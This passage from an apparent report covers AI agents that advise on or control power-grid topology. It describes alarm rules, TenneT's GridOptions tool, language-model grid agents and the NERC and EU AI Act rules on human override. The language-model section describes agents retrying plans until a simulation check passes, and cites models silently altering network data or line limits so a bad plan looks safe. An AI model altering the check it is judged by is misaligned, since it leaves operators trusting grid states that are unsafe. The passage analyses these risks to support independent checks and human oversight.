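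The organisers also tested a simple alarm rule on two other agents, neither of which completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for an agent that did nothing and in 10 for an expert agent that relied heavily on simulation. The organisers then extended the rule to simulate the loss of each line the opponent could attack, which raised the counts to 21 and 13.

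The alarm rule probably worked better for the do-nothing agent because that agent fails in predictable ways. A capable agent fixes the predictable problems, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. Improving an agent can therefore make its alarms less reliable unless the alarm rule improves too.

The contest did not test the handover. No simulated operator responded to an alarm, and the agent kept control until the grid failed or the week ended. On a real grid, the automatic fallback would have to keep the system running for the half-hour or so that the operator spends on the study.

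### Tools that advise operators

The organisers of the 2021 contest, several of them from RTE, wrote that purely autonomous agents would not be deployed "any time soon". GridOptions, which TenneT uses in the Netherlands, is the best-documented tool in a European control room. It recommends topology actions for the next day, and the operator decides whether to take them. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes it as the first decision support tool for topology actions to be deployed in real control rooms.

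The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where solar parks have increased congestion. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how it works:

1. On the evening before, the program loads TenneT's grid model and the power forecasts for the next day.
2. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout at every time step, with all equipment in service and after each outage. This step uses the DC approximation.
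3. It keeps a set of layouts that stay within limits for long periods.
4. It combines these into strategies, each of which is a schedule of layouts for the whole day. Some strategies favour low loadings and others favour little switching.
5. It selects 20 to 30 varied strategies and tests them in AC, again including outages, with the same commercial program that TenneT uses in daily operation.
6. The operator compares the results on a dashboard and chooses a strategy.

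This check is stricter than the ones most competition agents run, because the program has about an hour to finish instead of milliseconds. The final check marks high loadings in yellow or red on the dashboard but does not veto anything. The operator decides whether the loadings are acceptable. The version that Viebahn and colleagues describe uses exhaustive calculation and conventional optimisation rather than a learned agent, though they list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up.

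Fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, enough to bring a line from ρ = 1.1 to between 0.88 and 0.99. On one example day, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads at all but one time step. These results are promising, but Viebahn and colleagues left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article and do not report how often operators followed a recommendation.

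The day-ahead check also depends on forecasts that are many hours old when the operator switches anything. Viebahn and colleagues note that these forecasts are usually flawed and suggest testing the strategies again on real-time snapshots of the grid. Without that second test, a strategy that passed in the evening could overload a line the next afternoon.

The first deployment was simpler than the full design. Running the whole search every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar strategies each day. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the tool tests against each day's forecast. The search runs offline on past days, and the team updates the list about once a month after going through the new strategies with the operators. Like the competition agents' curated lists, the shortlist saves computing time, but it also means operators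 don't have to study new strategies every day.

In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) notes that GridOptions still gives advice in only one direction, and studies how operators and software could instead exchange information and learn from each other. AI4REALNET, a European research collaboration on AI for real network operations, is investigating similar questions. TenneT is also working with other operators on Hypervision, a concept for a single interface that would combine the control room's scattered tools. Koster cites RTE for Hypervision's guiding principle of giving the right information to the right person at the right time, but describes the concept as far beyond what is feasible in daily operation today.

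In simulation, agents can advise operators closer to real time. Dorfer and colleagues built a demonstration around their tree-search agent for the 118-substation grid. When the simulated grid becomes unsafe, the agent searches for topology actions that would relieve it and shows the operator a set of suggestions in less than a second. The operator picks one, then the program applies it to the simulated grid and displays the result. Dorfer and colleagues measured how quickly the suggestions arrive, which does not show whether people make better choices with them.

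The AC check is harder to speed up. According to a report published by NESO, Britain's system operator, DC calculations are fast enough to optimise line loadings, but AC power flow is still too slow for topology tools to use during the day. The report also finds that the existing tools' basic interfaces make them less effective in control rooms. TenneT has addressed part of the speed problem with ReFlow, a program that runs many security calculations in parallel (LF Energy, 2026).

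In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes a similar advisory role for machine learning, in which decision support systems offer operators insights and recommendations in real time.

None of these systems is a learned agent that changes a transmission grid without a person's approval. The European and American examples include no well-documented public case of such an agent, though one may exist. There are reports of autonomous voltage and dispatch control in China, but the European and American evidence cannot show how closely people supervise it.

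### Language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have also built agents around large language models, which can read a description of a grid problem, call a power-flow program and interpret the results. The simulation check has the same role as in earlier agents, but the usual fallback is to let the language model try again.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents an agent called GridDebugAgent, which deals with overloads, voltages more than 5% from nominal and power-flow calculations that do not converge. The agent first applies a set of diagnostic rules. It then queries the state of the network, proposes an action and applies it to a grid model, and a power-flow program calculates the result. If any limit is still violated, the agent uses the result to choose another action. The loop ends when the grid is secure or after 50 rounds.

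In one example, the agent disconnects a line in the first round, and the power flow shows high voltage at two buses. In the second round, it lowers the generators' set-points to correct this. This trial and error is harmless in a model. On a real grid, the operator would have to find a safe order for the two actions, because disconnecting the line first would cause high voltage until the set-points were lowered. Checking only the final state would not reveal this problem.

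*Grid-Agent* (2025) divides the work among several agents. One identifies the broken limits, a second plans a remedy, and a third carries out the plan on a separate copy of the grid. A fourth then runs a new analysis to check whether the plan has solved the problem without creating another. If the test fails, the system can plan again.

Neither loop includes a conventional controller that takes over when the language model fails to find a solution. GridDebugAgent can finish its 50 rounds with limits still broken. If each round took ten seconds, the 50 rounds would take more than eight minutes, over half the time an overloaded line stays in service in the contests. To use such an agent in real time, a designer would need to set a much earlier deadline and choose a fallback that is ready by then.

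Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the check will pass a bad plan. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 2% of bad plans, and every plan the agent proposes is bad. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 plans gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A safety margin that is large enough for a single proposal may therefore be too small for an agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes.

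Testing several plans at once would save time but would not remove this risk. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) notes that most language-model agents for power systems run one simulation per step, and that some only advise a human. Its system, AgentiGrid, runs many variants in parallel, so the agent spends less time waiting for the language model between simulations. AgentiGrid is for planning studies, where people can still catch a wrong answer before acting on it.

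A more serious problem arises if the language model writes or edits the simulation. *PFAgent* (2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose models invented technical details and silently altered the network's specifications, even in simple power-flow tasks. In the triangle of three buses, if the model changed the limit of line 1–3 from 95 to 105 MW, doing nothing would pass the check at ρ = 0.95, although the real loading is 1.05. The check is independent of the agent only if a separate program loads the grid data and applies the limits, and the language model cannot change the data or the limits.

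### Rules on fallback and human override

In North America, NERC's general operating standards apply whatever software a control room uses. Its standard PER-003 requires companies to staff the real-time positions that control the main grid with certified system operators. A company that let an agent make most of the decisions would still need certified people on duty. The standards also require the regular security assessments and the reports of lost monitoring described earlier, so the company would still have to know the state of its grid if the agent failed.

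The European Union's AI Act addresses AI directly, but its strictest duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions for an AI system used in electricity supply:

- The provider intends it as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical infrastructure.
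- Its use concerns the management and operation of the supply.
- The organisation using it is a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The draft excludes systems that only inform people or optimise cost and performance. A learned agent that switches lines by itself to prevent overloads would probably count as a safety component, because it directly prevents damage. A shield that uses AI may count too, since the draft also covers systems that supervise another system with a safety function.

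Advisory tools are harder to classify. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. The examples that are not high-risk include a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check and another that warns the control centre of a coming outage. An alarm like the ones in the 2021 contest looks closest to the outage warning. A tool such as GridOptions could be classified either way, because it supports decisions about how power flows through the grid but takes no action itself.

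The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the category that includes critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

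Once the duties apply, Article 14 of the Act will require that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is running. They must be able to disregard or override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Article 15 will require the system to be robust, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

Stopping the agent may not make the grid safe. If an operator stops it while line 1–3 in the triangle is at ρ = 1.05, the agent does no further harm, but protection will still trip the line within minutes. The grid also keeps the agent's last layout, which the operator may never have used. A stop button should therefore also start a tested fallback or give control to an operator who already knows the current layout, which lines are overloaded and how soon they will trip.
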